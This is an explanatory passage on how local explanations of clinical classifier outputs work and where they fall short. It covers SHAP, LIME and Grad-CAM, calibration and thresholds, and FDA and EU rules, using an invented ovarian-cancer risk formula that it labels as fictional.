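# Explaining Individual Classifier Decisions in Clinical Decision Support

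## What a clinical classifier outputs and what a per-case explanation is

A clinical classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient and estimates whether that patient has, or will develop, a particular condition. Hospitals run classifiers inside clinical decision support systems, software that shows doctors and nurses alerts, reminders and recommendations while they work. Decision support began in the late 1950s with rule-based systems, as Gambetti, Han and colleagues recount in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025). Modern systems often use machine learning instead, in which an algorithm derives the model from the records of past patients. Developers attach explanations to such a model's outputs because a doctor cannot read and dispute millions of learned numbers the way she could a rule written by another doctor.

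A per-case explanation, usually called a local explanation in the research literature, is an account of why a classifier gave its output for one patient. It may take the form of a bar chart of the inputs that raised the score, a coloured patch on an X-ray, a sentence, or a similar patient from the archive. Its reader has to decide whether to follow the output for that patient, knowing it may be wrong.

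### From patient data to an alert

Gambetti and colleagues describe a decision support system as having a back end and a front end. The back end runs the model on the electronic health record, which holds structured entries such as laboratory values, as well as free text and images. The front end shows the clinician the patient's data, alerts and recommendations, but only sometimes explanations. The model converts the data into a risk score, which is its estimate of the probability that the patient has or will have a given condition. The system raises an alert if the score is at or above a threshold.

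A small invented example shows both steps. Five women each have a mass on an ovary, and a doctor must decide whom to refer to a cancer surgeon. The model uses the woman's age and two blood markers, CA125 and HE4, proteins whose levels often rise in ovarian cancer. The markers are real. The weights, the threshold and the patients are fictional, and nobody should use the formula on a real person:

log-odds of cancer = −2 + 1.0 × (doublings of CA125 above 35 U/mL) + 1.5 × (HE4 raised: 1 if yes, 0 if no) + 0.5 × (decades of age above 50)

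The odds of cancer are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Models of this type add evidence on the log-odds scale because a sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The model converts log-odds z back into a probability p with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Values below their reference points count as negative, so a CA125 of 17.5, half of 35, enters the sum as −1.

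Patient A has a CA125 of 280, which is 35 doubled three times. Her HE4 is raised and she is 60. Her log-odds are −2 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3, which gives a risk score of 0.95. The same arithmetic gives the other four scores.

| Patient | CA125 (U/mL) | HE4 | Age | Log-odds | Risk score | Result at threshold 0.30 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | raised | 60 | 3.0 | 0.95 | alert | cancer |
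| B | 70 | normal | 40 | −1.5 | 0.18 | no alert | cancer |
| C | 17.5 | normal | 50 | −3.0 | 0.05 | no alert | benign |
| D | 140 | normal | 40 | −0.5 | 0.38 | alert | benign |
| E | 70 | normal | 50 | −1.0 | 0.27 | no alert | unknown |

The 0.30 threshold is a human choice that depends on how bad people think each kind of mistake is. Let L be the harm of missing a cancer and F the harm of a needless referral. Referring a woman with risk p has lower expected harm than not referring her when p × L > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + L). A threshold of 0.30 therefore suits a clinic that considers a missed cancer 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless referral. A clinic that considered it nine times as bad would set its threshold at 0.10, and the system would then also raise alerts for B and E.

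### The four outcomes

Comparing the classifier's label with the patient's true condition gives four possible results. A is a true positive because she has cancer and the system raised an alert. C is a true negative. D is a false positive, or false alarm, which is a patient without the condition whom the classifier labels positive. B is a false negative, or missed case, which is a patient with the condition whom the classifier labels negative. E can't be placed in any of these groups yet because her outcome is unknown. She is also a borderline case, since a CA125 of 78 instead of 70 would have triggered an alert.

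Five patients are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and those frequencies matter. Another example classifier detects a condition that 20 of 1,000 patients have. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 true positives | 98 false positives | 114 |
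| No alert | 4 false negatives | 882 true negatives | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alerts, 16 (14%) are correct, so a nurse who answers them finds a healthy patient about six times out of seven. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both respectable, but the disease is so rare that false alarms from 10% of the 980 healthy people far outnumber true alarms from 80% of the 20 ill ones. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same classifier would give 160 true and 80 false alarms, and two alerts in three would be correct.

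The four missed patients are among the 886 people with no alert, about one in 220 of them. A clinician can look into the 114 alerts one at a time but has no comparable way to go through the 886. If the system explains only alerts, none of the four will have an explanation.

Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The classifier classifies 898 of 1,000 patients correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly but miss every ill patient.

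### Calibration

The threshold rule above works only if the risk scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of patients scored 30% should have the condition. Developers check calibration by sorting patients into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share of patients who turned out to be ill. A model that passes this check in one hospital can fail it in another where the disease is more common.

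Calibration is separate from the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones. If a programming error halved every score in the ovarian-mass example and the clinic halved its threshold to 0.15, the system would raise alerts for the same women, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but every probability on the screen would be half of what it should be. Conversely, a program that gave all 1,000 patients in the table above a score of 0.02 would be calibrated for that group but could not distinguish the ill patients from the healthy ones.

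B's score of 0.18 is not necessarily a mistake, even though the pathologist found cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 18 of every 100 women with that score have cancer, and B is one of them. D is one of the 62 in 100 women with a score of 0.38 whose mass is benign. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier therefore produces missed cases and false alarms. Explaining the score in those cases will not uncover a malfunction, because there was none, and the doctor would instead need information that the model never had.

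### Explaining a model and explaining a case

A global explanation describes how a classifier behaves across a whole set of patients, while a per-case explanation covers one patient. The two can emphasize different inputs. In the ovarian-mass formula, a raised HE4 multiplies the odds of cancer by about 4.5, a larger factor than for one doubling of CA125 or one decade of age, so a global explanation would make HE4 prominent. But D's HE4 is normal and did not help lift her score over the threshold. The alert came from two doublings of CA125.

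The online chapter *Explaining Models and Predictions* uses a real laboratory example, a model that estimates the probability that saline from a patient's drip has contaminated a blood sample. A global plot shows this probability rising with chloride concentration across the whole data set. For one sample with a very high score, SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs, attributes the score mostly to a rise in chloride since the previous sample, the high chloride itself and a fall in calcium. Averaging or plotting such per-case results over many samples also gives a global picture. Developers need that picture to find abnormal or inequitable behaviour in a model, but it is of little use to a clinician deciding about one patient.

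According to the chapter, the explanation matches what saline contamination should look like, which adds confidence in the prediction. That inference is natural, but it doesn't distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, and much of the later evidence depends on that distinction. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computed, and plausible if it looks medically sensible to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

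In the ovarian-mass example, suppose A's doctor read on the screen that the irregular outline of the mass on ultrasound pointed to cancer. Any gynaecologist would find that sensible, but it would be false as an account of the score, since the formula has no ultrasound input. Now suppose a different model was trained on data from a hospital where doctors ordered HE4 only for women they already suspected of having cancer, and it learned to give weight to the order itself. A faithful explanation would list "HE4 test ordered" as a reason for a high score. That would look odd, but it would be useful because it would show that the score reflected what the doctors already suspected.

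How hard it is to explain a classifier's output faithfully depends on the model. Gambetti and colleagues separate intrinsically interpretable models, such as linear formulas and decision trees, from those that need post hoc methods, which developers apply after training without changing the model. The ovarian-mass formula is intrinsically interpretable. A doctor with a calculator can reproduce every score, so the formula is its own faithful explanation. For a deep neural network that reads scans, a post hoc method has to summarise a very long computation in a form a person can understand, and developers need to test whether the summary is faithful.

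An explanation can be faithful and plausible even when the classifier's result is wrong. B has cancer, but she received a low score because her CA125 was modest, her HE4 was normal and she was 40. This explanation is faithful because it matches what the formula computed, and plausible because it is sound medical reasoning.

### Appropriate reliance

Clinicians rely on a system appropriately when they follow it where it is right and override it where it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and the reverse mistake is overriding it when it is right. For the ovarian masses, the doctor has to decide without seeing the "truth" column. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting the results for A and C, referring B despite the missing alert, and dismissing the alert for D.

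A clinician can be right about most patients without meeting this standard. Among the 1,000 patients, a clinician who follows every output is right 898 times and over-relies 102 times. A clinician who is tired of false alarms and ignores every alarm is right 980 times but leaves 20 patients untreated. Neither is judging individual cases. Researchers testing explanations therefore have to report separately what clinicians did when the classifier was right and what they did when it was wrong. An explanation that only makes clinicians more trusting will improve their decisions when the classifier is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

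### Who asks for explanations, and what the rules require

Researchers usually have clinicians in mind as the audience for explanations. In their survey, Gambetti and colleagues report that doctors often hesitate to adopt recommendations from models they cannot interpret, and that administrators and developers have needs of their own. Little research has examined whether explanations meet those needs. They searched leading venues for studies published after 2017 that had built a usable system and collected clinicians' feedback on it, and found 17. Patients and regulators also have an interest in explanations, though the law requires less than people often suppose.

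In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much clinical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier, gives the agency's current interpretation of them. To qualify, the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG trace. It must work from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Criterion 4, which concerns explanation, requires the software to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

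To meet Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, on what data, and how it performed in validation studies. Most of this concerns the model as a whole. For the individual patient, FDA recommends showing relevant information together with what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted input values. If the laboratory had never measured B's HE4 and the software had silently entered a zero, her score would still be 0.18, and her doctor would mistake a missing test for a reassuring result. FDA adds that seeing clearly how the logic applied to the patient will help the clinician. It does not prescribe an explanation method, and developers may use another approach that achieves the same independent review.

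Software must meet Criterion 4 to avoid device regulation, but meeting it does not exempt software that is a device for other reasons. A classifier that reads X-rays, for example, is a device no matter how good its explanations are. Software for time-critical decisions fails the criterion because FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for an independent review. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it otherwise meets the criteria. It would still oversee the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the revision moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the agency's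 overall approach, and that FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

The limit stems from a concern about automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her. In the count above, the 98 false alarms could lead to errors of commission and the four missed cases to errors of omission.

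The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical classifier normally qualifies under Annex I if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the medical-device regulations, while Annex III separately lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, here the hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Neither article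 explicitly requires a per-case explanation, although one could argue that nobody can correctly interpret an opaque score without one. The phrase "where applicable" suggests that the legislators expected some systems to have no explanation function.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the products with the later date. Two other provisions could reduce the effect on medicine. The European Commission may limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must adopt the acts setting those limits by 2 August 2027. A type of system lawfully on the market before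 the new rules apply may also stay there without additional obligations unless its design changes significantly.

The "right to explanation" in the AI Act usually refers to Article 86, which does not cover most medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right belongs to a person significantly affected by a deployer's decision that is based on the output of an Annex III system. A classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so the article does not cover it. Some systems fall under both annexes, as the European Union acknowledges in the Omnibus, and the right can apply to these. The clearest medical candidate is emergency patient triage, which the 2024 text of Annex III includes. Even then, the patient can demand only an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, which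 is much less than a breakdown of her score.

The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the right in Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the delayed part, so the right may have little effect before December 2027.

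Patients not covered by Article 86 may still have a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points to one under Articles 15 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which takes precedence over the AI Act's version where it applies. But Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may well not cover a decision that a doctor makes herself after weighing a risk score.

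## Explaining a risk score by feature contributions

A feature contribution is the amount by which one input raised or lowered a patient's score relative to a reference. For a woman with an ovarian mass, the reference could be the average woman at the same clinic. The explanation then divides the difference between her score and the reference score among CA125, HE4 and age. The best-known way to do this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

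### The Shapley value

Sharing credit is easy when each input adds a fixed amount. It gets harder when the effect of one input depends on the others, because the input that comes first may then seem to do most of the work. Shapley's answer was to average over all orders. Start with no inputs known, reveal them one at a time, record how far the expected score moves when each one appears, and repeat for every possible order. An input's contribution is its average movement:

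φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, S runs over every subset that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two subsets that contain one other input, and 1/3 when S contains both other inputs.

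The movements in any one order add up to the difference between the reference score and the patient's score, so the contributions, which are the averages of these movements, do too. This property is called additivity. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that meet two further conditions. An input that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero, and if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every situation, its contribution does not fall. The proof shows how to share the credit once someone has chosen v, but not which v to choose, and most disputes about SHAP are about that choice.

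A model trained on CA125, HE4 and age can't run with HE4 left out, so SHAP needs a stand-in for the missing value. It usually fills in values from a reference group, often a sample of the training data, runs the model with each one and averages the outputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, so Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, uses only some of the subsets and estimates the contributions by weighted linear regression. The regression gives the most weight to subsets with almost none or almost all of the inputs. Because Kernel SHAP samples the subsets, two runs can give somewhat different contributions for the same patient. Tree SHAP is a faster method for models made of decision trees, and *Interpretable machine learning with tree-based shapley additive explanations* (Bifarin, 2023) describes it as exact. It follows the branches of the trees, and its running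 time depends on the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with every extra input.

### Two references for the same patient

The ovarian-mass model doesn't need these methods because its formula is linear. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average. Suppose the women who come to the clinic with a mass average one doubling of CA125, 40% of them have a raised HE4, and their average age is 50. The reference log-odds are then −2 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0 = −0.4.

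Patient A has three doublings, so CA125 contributes 1.0 × (3 − 1) = +2.0. Her raised HE4 contributes 1.5 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.9, and her age contributes +0.5. Adding these to the baseline of −0.4 gives log-odds of 3.0, which correspond to her risk score of 0.95. Patient B also has cancer but triggered no alert. CA125 contributes 0 because B's level of 70 is exactly the clinic average, while HE4 contributes −0.6 and age −0.5, giving log-odds of −1.5.

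We can now compare B only with women whose masses turned out to be benign. We assume that they average 0 doublings and 45 years of age, and that 10% have a raised HE4.

| Patient B | Compared with all women with a mass | Compared with women with benign masses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-odds | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| CA125 of 70 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Normal HE4 | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| Age 40 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Log-odds | −1.5 | −1.5 |
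| Risk score | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The score is unchanged, but CA125, which contributed nothing before, now counts towards cancer. Both columns are faithful to the model. One explains why B's score is lower than that of a typical woman at the clinic, and the other explains why it is higher than that of a typical woman with a benign mass. A doctor who wonders whether B has cancer probably cares more about the second comparison, but if the screen doesn't name the reference, the doctor has to guess which comparison it shows.

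The contributions are measured against the clinic average, not the alert threshold. D, the false alarm, has contributions of +1.0, −0.6 and −0.5, which sum to −0.1. Two of the three lower her score, yet she set off an alert because the average woman in this clinic is already above the 0.30 threshold, with log-odds of −0.4, or a probability of about 0.40.

The same thing happens with real data. In *The Dynamics of Explainability*, Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) trained a heart-disease classifier on 297 patient records and explained its classification of a 41-year-old as healthy, using four comparison groups: the ordinary training data, a balanced mix, patients with the same result and patients with the opposite result. The ranking of inputs based on the ordinary training data had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with each of the other three rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order.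 They also found that the three top-ranked inputs were enough to keep the classification unchanged, while the other inputs varied, for 46% of patients when the comparison group was the ordinary training data and for 86% when it was patients with the opposite result. This is a small demonstration on one dataset, but it gives some support to comparing the patient with the group the doctor wants to distinguish them from.

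### Reading a waterfall or force plot

A waterfall plot shows the contributions as a staircase of bars, one for each input. The staircase starts at the reference score, each bar moves the total right or left, and the last bar ends at the patient's score. Bars that raise the score are usually red, and bars that lower it are usually blue. A force plot lays the same bars end to end on a single line, with red and blue meeting at the patient's score.

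When reading a plot of feature contributions, the scale on the axis matters more than the colours. *Non-invasive prediction of detrusor underactivity in benign prostatic hyperplasia* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) plots, in log-odds, how much each feature contributes to the predicted risk that a man with an enlarged prostate also has a weak bladder muscle. One man has a risk score of 0.97. His thick bladder wall contributes +2.52, the urine left after voiding +1.01, the protrusion of the prostate into the bladder +0.95 and his urine flow rate −0.72. Bifarin's waterfall plot looks much the same, but its axis shows probability. It starts at 0.55, the model's average output, and ends at 0.80, the estimated probability that a urine sample came from a man. A bar of +0.25 would add 25 percentage points to the probability on Bifarin's plot, but would multiply the odds by 1.28 on the plots by Gao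 and colleagues.

Contributions in log-odds don't translate into fixed amounts of probability because the curve between the two is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A's CA125 adds 2.0 to her log-odds wherever it comes in the order, which multiplies her odds by 7.4. If it comes first, it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.83, a gain of 43 percentage points, but if it comes after HE4 and age, it raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.95, a gain of 22. Getting contributions in probability requires running the Shapley calculation again on that scale. With one imaginary average woman as the reference, the calculation gives A about 33 points for CA125, 14 for HE4 and 8 for age.

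For the same reason, bars of equal length can matter more for one patient than for another. Another decade of age adds 0.5 to anyone's log-odds in this model. It would raise C's risk from 0.05 to 0.08, which makes no practical difference, and D's from 0.38 to 0.50.

### LIME, and why methods disagree

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many altered copies of the patient's case and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a short linear formula, to the results, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee point out that Kernel SHAP is the same kind of regression with different weights. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so its contributions need not add up to the patient's score.

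If LIME made very small changes to the ovarian-mass patients' data and fitted the risk scores as probabilities, it would estimate the slope of the score around each patient. The score rises by about 15 percentage points per doubling of CA125 around B, but by only about 4.5 points around A, whose score is already close to its ceiling. LIME would therefore make CA125 look more important for B than for A, whereas SHAP, with the clinic average as its reference, gives A's CA125 the largest contribution and B's none. Both calculations are correct. LIME's slope describes how the score would respond to a small change from the patient's current values, while a SHAP contribution reflects how far the patient already is from the reference.

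Lundberg and Lee found large differences between LIME and SHAP values for a single decision tree, so the model can't be the source of the disagreement. In hospital practice, the model often changes as well. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the coefficients of a regression model, SHAP values and the output of Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method for neural networks. The models used records from two Brisbane hospitals to predict children's readmission within 30 days and adults' deterioration within eight hours. Agreement was mostly poor to moderate. For readmission, all three approaches ranked the number of previous stays first. For deterioration, oxygen saturation was the only input in all three top-five lists. The regression and SHAP ranked length of stay first, while Deep Taylor Decomposition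 ranked the patient's level of consciousness first.

These lists summarize whole datasets, so they can't show how often two explanations of one patient would disagree. The methods also explained different kinds of model, so some of the disagreement must come from the models. Two classifiers can be about equally accurate and still rely on different inputs, especially when the inputs carry overlapping information.

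### Correlated inputs

Overlapping information also causes problems within a single model. Women with a very high CA125 usually have a raised HE4 too, but SHAP fills in a missing HE4 from the whole reference group, regardless of CA125. The model then scores combinations that doctors rarely see and that the training data barely covered.

The alternative is to fill the gap with values that fit what is already known about the patient. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way and treat independence between inputs as a simplifying assumption. But this version can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose the ovarian-mass formula had no HE4 term, and women with a raised HE4 averaged two doublings of CA125 instead of the clinic's one. If the program reveals A's HE4 first, the expected log-odds rise by 1.0, because a raised HE4 suggests a high CA125, and her actual CA125 then adds another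 1.0. If it reveals CA125 first, CA125 adds 2.0 and HE4 adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, HE4 gets +0.5 even though the formula doesn't use it. With the independence assumption, HE4 would get 0 and CA125 would get +2.0.

A developer has to choose between a calculation that relies on unrealistic patients and one that credits inputs the model doesn't use. The independence version seems safer for checking what the model computed, since a doctor who sees HE4 on the screen will assume that the model used it. That version is still a poor guide when the model behaves erratically on combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data.

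### What a contribution cannot tell the reader

People often want to know whether the score would fall if a particular value were lower, but a feature can have a positive contribution even when lowering its value would raise the score. Lundberg and Lee's user study includes an example. They invented a sickness score that is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, each symptom adds 5 if it is added first and subtracts 3 if it is added second, and SHAP averages these to give each a contribution of +1. The participants divided the credit much more like SHAP than like LIME, but curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

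The same is true of the bladder model, in which Gao and colleagues found that walls thinner than 3 mm or thicker than 6 mm raised the score, while walls of about 4 mm lowered it. A man with a very thin wall therefore gets a positive contribution for thickness, even though a slightly thicker wall would lower his score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about such cases, which covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the difference between the patient's score and the average score in the reference group. It is linear if, when inputs act separately, each contribution depends only on that input's own part of the model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks. A reader might use a contribution to guess how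 the model behaves near the patient, for instance whether the score rises or falls with that input. If the model comes from a flexible enough class, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity of her guess can't add up to more than 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

The proof uses SHAP's dependence on the reference group. If the model's outputs stay fixed near the patient but change for distant reference patients, the contribution can take any value. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this, but linear formulas aren't, so the theorem doesn't apply to the ovarian-mass log-odds. A reader who knows A's CA125 and the clinic average can calculate the weight of 1.0 from the contribution of +2.0. This isn't possible for B, because her value equals the average and the contribution is zero whatever the weight.

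A guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, and the methods might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three sets of images, none of them clinical. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but not reliably, and no method did well on images. One remedy is to change the input and run the model again. For ten inputs of a smoothly varying model, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the inputs matter, with no false positives. By the same formula, one input needs only five runs. To find out whether a lower CA125 would cancel an alert, a doctor would do better with a button that recalculates the score than with a bar chart.

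The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem does not justify that inference.

### The dispute over irrelevant inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that Shapley values, even when computed exactly, can be zero for a relevant input and non-zero for an irrelevant one. In this line of work, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values alone guarantee the classifier's result.

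Even with a simple rule, SHAP can assign a nonzero contribution to a test result that is irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a program outputs 1, an alert, if either HE4 or CA125 is raised, and the four combinations of results are equally common. The average output, used as the reference, is then 0.75. If a woman has a raised HE4 and a normal CA125, her HE4 guarantees the alert by itself, so her CA125 is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives HE4 +0.375 and CA125 −0.125. CA125's contribution is negative because a normal CA125 makes an alert less likely when HE4 is unknown.

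Whether that is a flaw depends on what the reader means by importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that relevance and contribution are different measures and need not agree. It replies that, for some classifiers, an input of the greatest importance has a contribution of zero, which contradicts the usual interpretation of the values. B's CA125 is an everyday example. Its contribution is zero, but nobody could guarantee that B stays below the threshold without knowing its value.

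The answer is convincing about how people read zeros, but it is weaker as a criticism of the mathematics, which guarantees only that an input gets zero if it changes nothing in any subset. It does not guarantee that an input with a score of zero changes nothing, and in the either-marker rule CA125 does change something when HE4 is unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and predicts that Shapley-based explanations in high-risk fields will "inevitably" lead people to credit unimportant inputs. The evidence does not support so strong a prediction. The early results came from checking every possible function of a few inputs, a method that *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges does not scale. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) later proved that an irrelevant input can receive the largest score, again in classifiers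 constructed for the purpose. These examples show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in a hospital model.

Later papers in this line of work repair SHAP instead of rejecting it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacing v, the function that assigns a value to each subset of inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces SHAP's flaws to v alone and keeps Shapley's formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out conditions for the replacement. One is that an input's score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant, which would give CA125 a score of zero in the either-marker rule.

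### Contributions are not causes

Even a perfect account of how the classifier calculated a score wouldn't establish what causes a patient's illness, because the classifier learned from patterns in old records. CA125 doesn't cause ovarian cancer, and a drug that lowered it would improve A's risk score without treating her tumour. In the Brisbane deterioration model, the number of vital signs that staff had recorded was among the top inputs. Brankovic and colleagues interpreted this number as a sign of closer care, so there is no reason to expect patients to improve if nurses stopped taking the measurements.

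Published reports blur this distinction. Gao and colleagues call the flow rate that lowered one man's score "protective", a word doctors normally use for things that prevent disease. Bifarin states that an explanation of a prediction does not imply causation. A doctor needs a trial or a careful causal analysis to learn what a treatment would change, because a feature contribution does not measure that effect, whichever reference group is used.

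### When clinicians don't know the features

A feature's contribution is hard to understand if the feature itself is. Between 2022 and 2024, interviewers showed a SHAP display to 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany who deal with cachexia, a wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer. The display came from a neural network tool, still in development, meant to detect the syndrome early from PET/CT scans. It listed the inputs that had supposedly influenced the result most for an imaginary patient, such as measurements of particular muscles, the pancreas and body fat.

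Seven of the 13 called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. One wanted to check whether a wrongly entered weight had caused the alert, a check that feature contributions support well. Seven said they were familiar with the listed features, but further questioning showed that several knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the display to judge whether the result was valid. The two who said they could were both nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans every day.

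Thirteen interviews about one invented patient can't establish how common the problem is. They record what clinicians believed they could do, and only a trial could test whether the display would change their decisions. The cause of the difficulty is still general, because SHAP explains a score in terms of whatever inputs the developers chose. Here those inputs suited the specialists who read the scans, but not the oncologists and palliative-care doctors who would have to explain the alert to a patient. Including the explanation in the scan report may not help much, since one of the nuclear medicine specialists expected colleagues to read only the report's conclusion.

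## Heat maps and written reasons

Feature contributions suit a model whose inputs have names, such as CA125 or age. An X-ray has up to four million pixels, and a list of each pixel's contribution would be useless to a radiologist, so developers usually explain image classifiers with a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the areas that contributed most to the result. Language models can give a reason in ordinary sentences. Both are easier to understand than a waterfall plot, but neither gives the reader contributions to add up and check against the score.

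### How Grad-CAM builds a heat map

The best-known method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for convolutional neural networks, which run many small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones to detect more complex structures. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because the layers after it do not preserve position.

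The program first calculates a gradient for every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the score for the disease, y, would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. The program then averages the gradients of each map into a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells in the map. Next, the program multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

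heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, it stretches this small grid to the size of the image and lays it on top in colour.

The ovarian-mass formula has no image input, so this example uses another invented model, a network that estimates the log-odds of cancer from an ultrasound scan. Its last layer has two feature maps of four cells each. Map 1 responds to irregular solid tissue and map 2 to smooth, fluid-filled tissue. (Real networks have hundreds or thousands of feature maps, none of them labeled.) For one scan, the gradients in map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, averaging 0.5, and those in map 2 are −0.2, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.8, averaging −0.5.

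| Quarter of the scan | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.5 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2.0 | 0 |

The top left turns red, the bottom left gets a faint tint and the right half stays clear. In the weighted sum, the bottom right counted against cancer as heavily as the top left counted for it. But on the screen, the bottom right looks the same as the top right, where the two maps cancelled out.

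### What happens when the result is negative

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those areas probably belong to some other category. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, this keeps the dog out of the heat map for "cat", and the maps located objects less accurately without it. But if a classifier only distinguishes disease from no disease, the other category is "no disease", so Grad-CAM discards the evidence that produced a negative result. The same rule would erase every bar of patient B's waterfall plot, since none of her contributions was positive relative to the clinic average.

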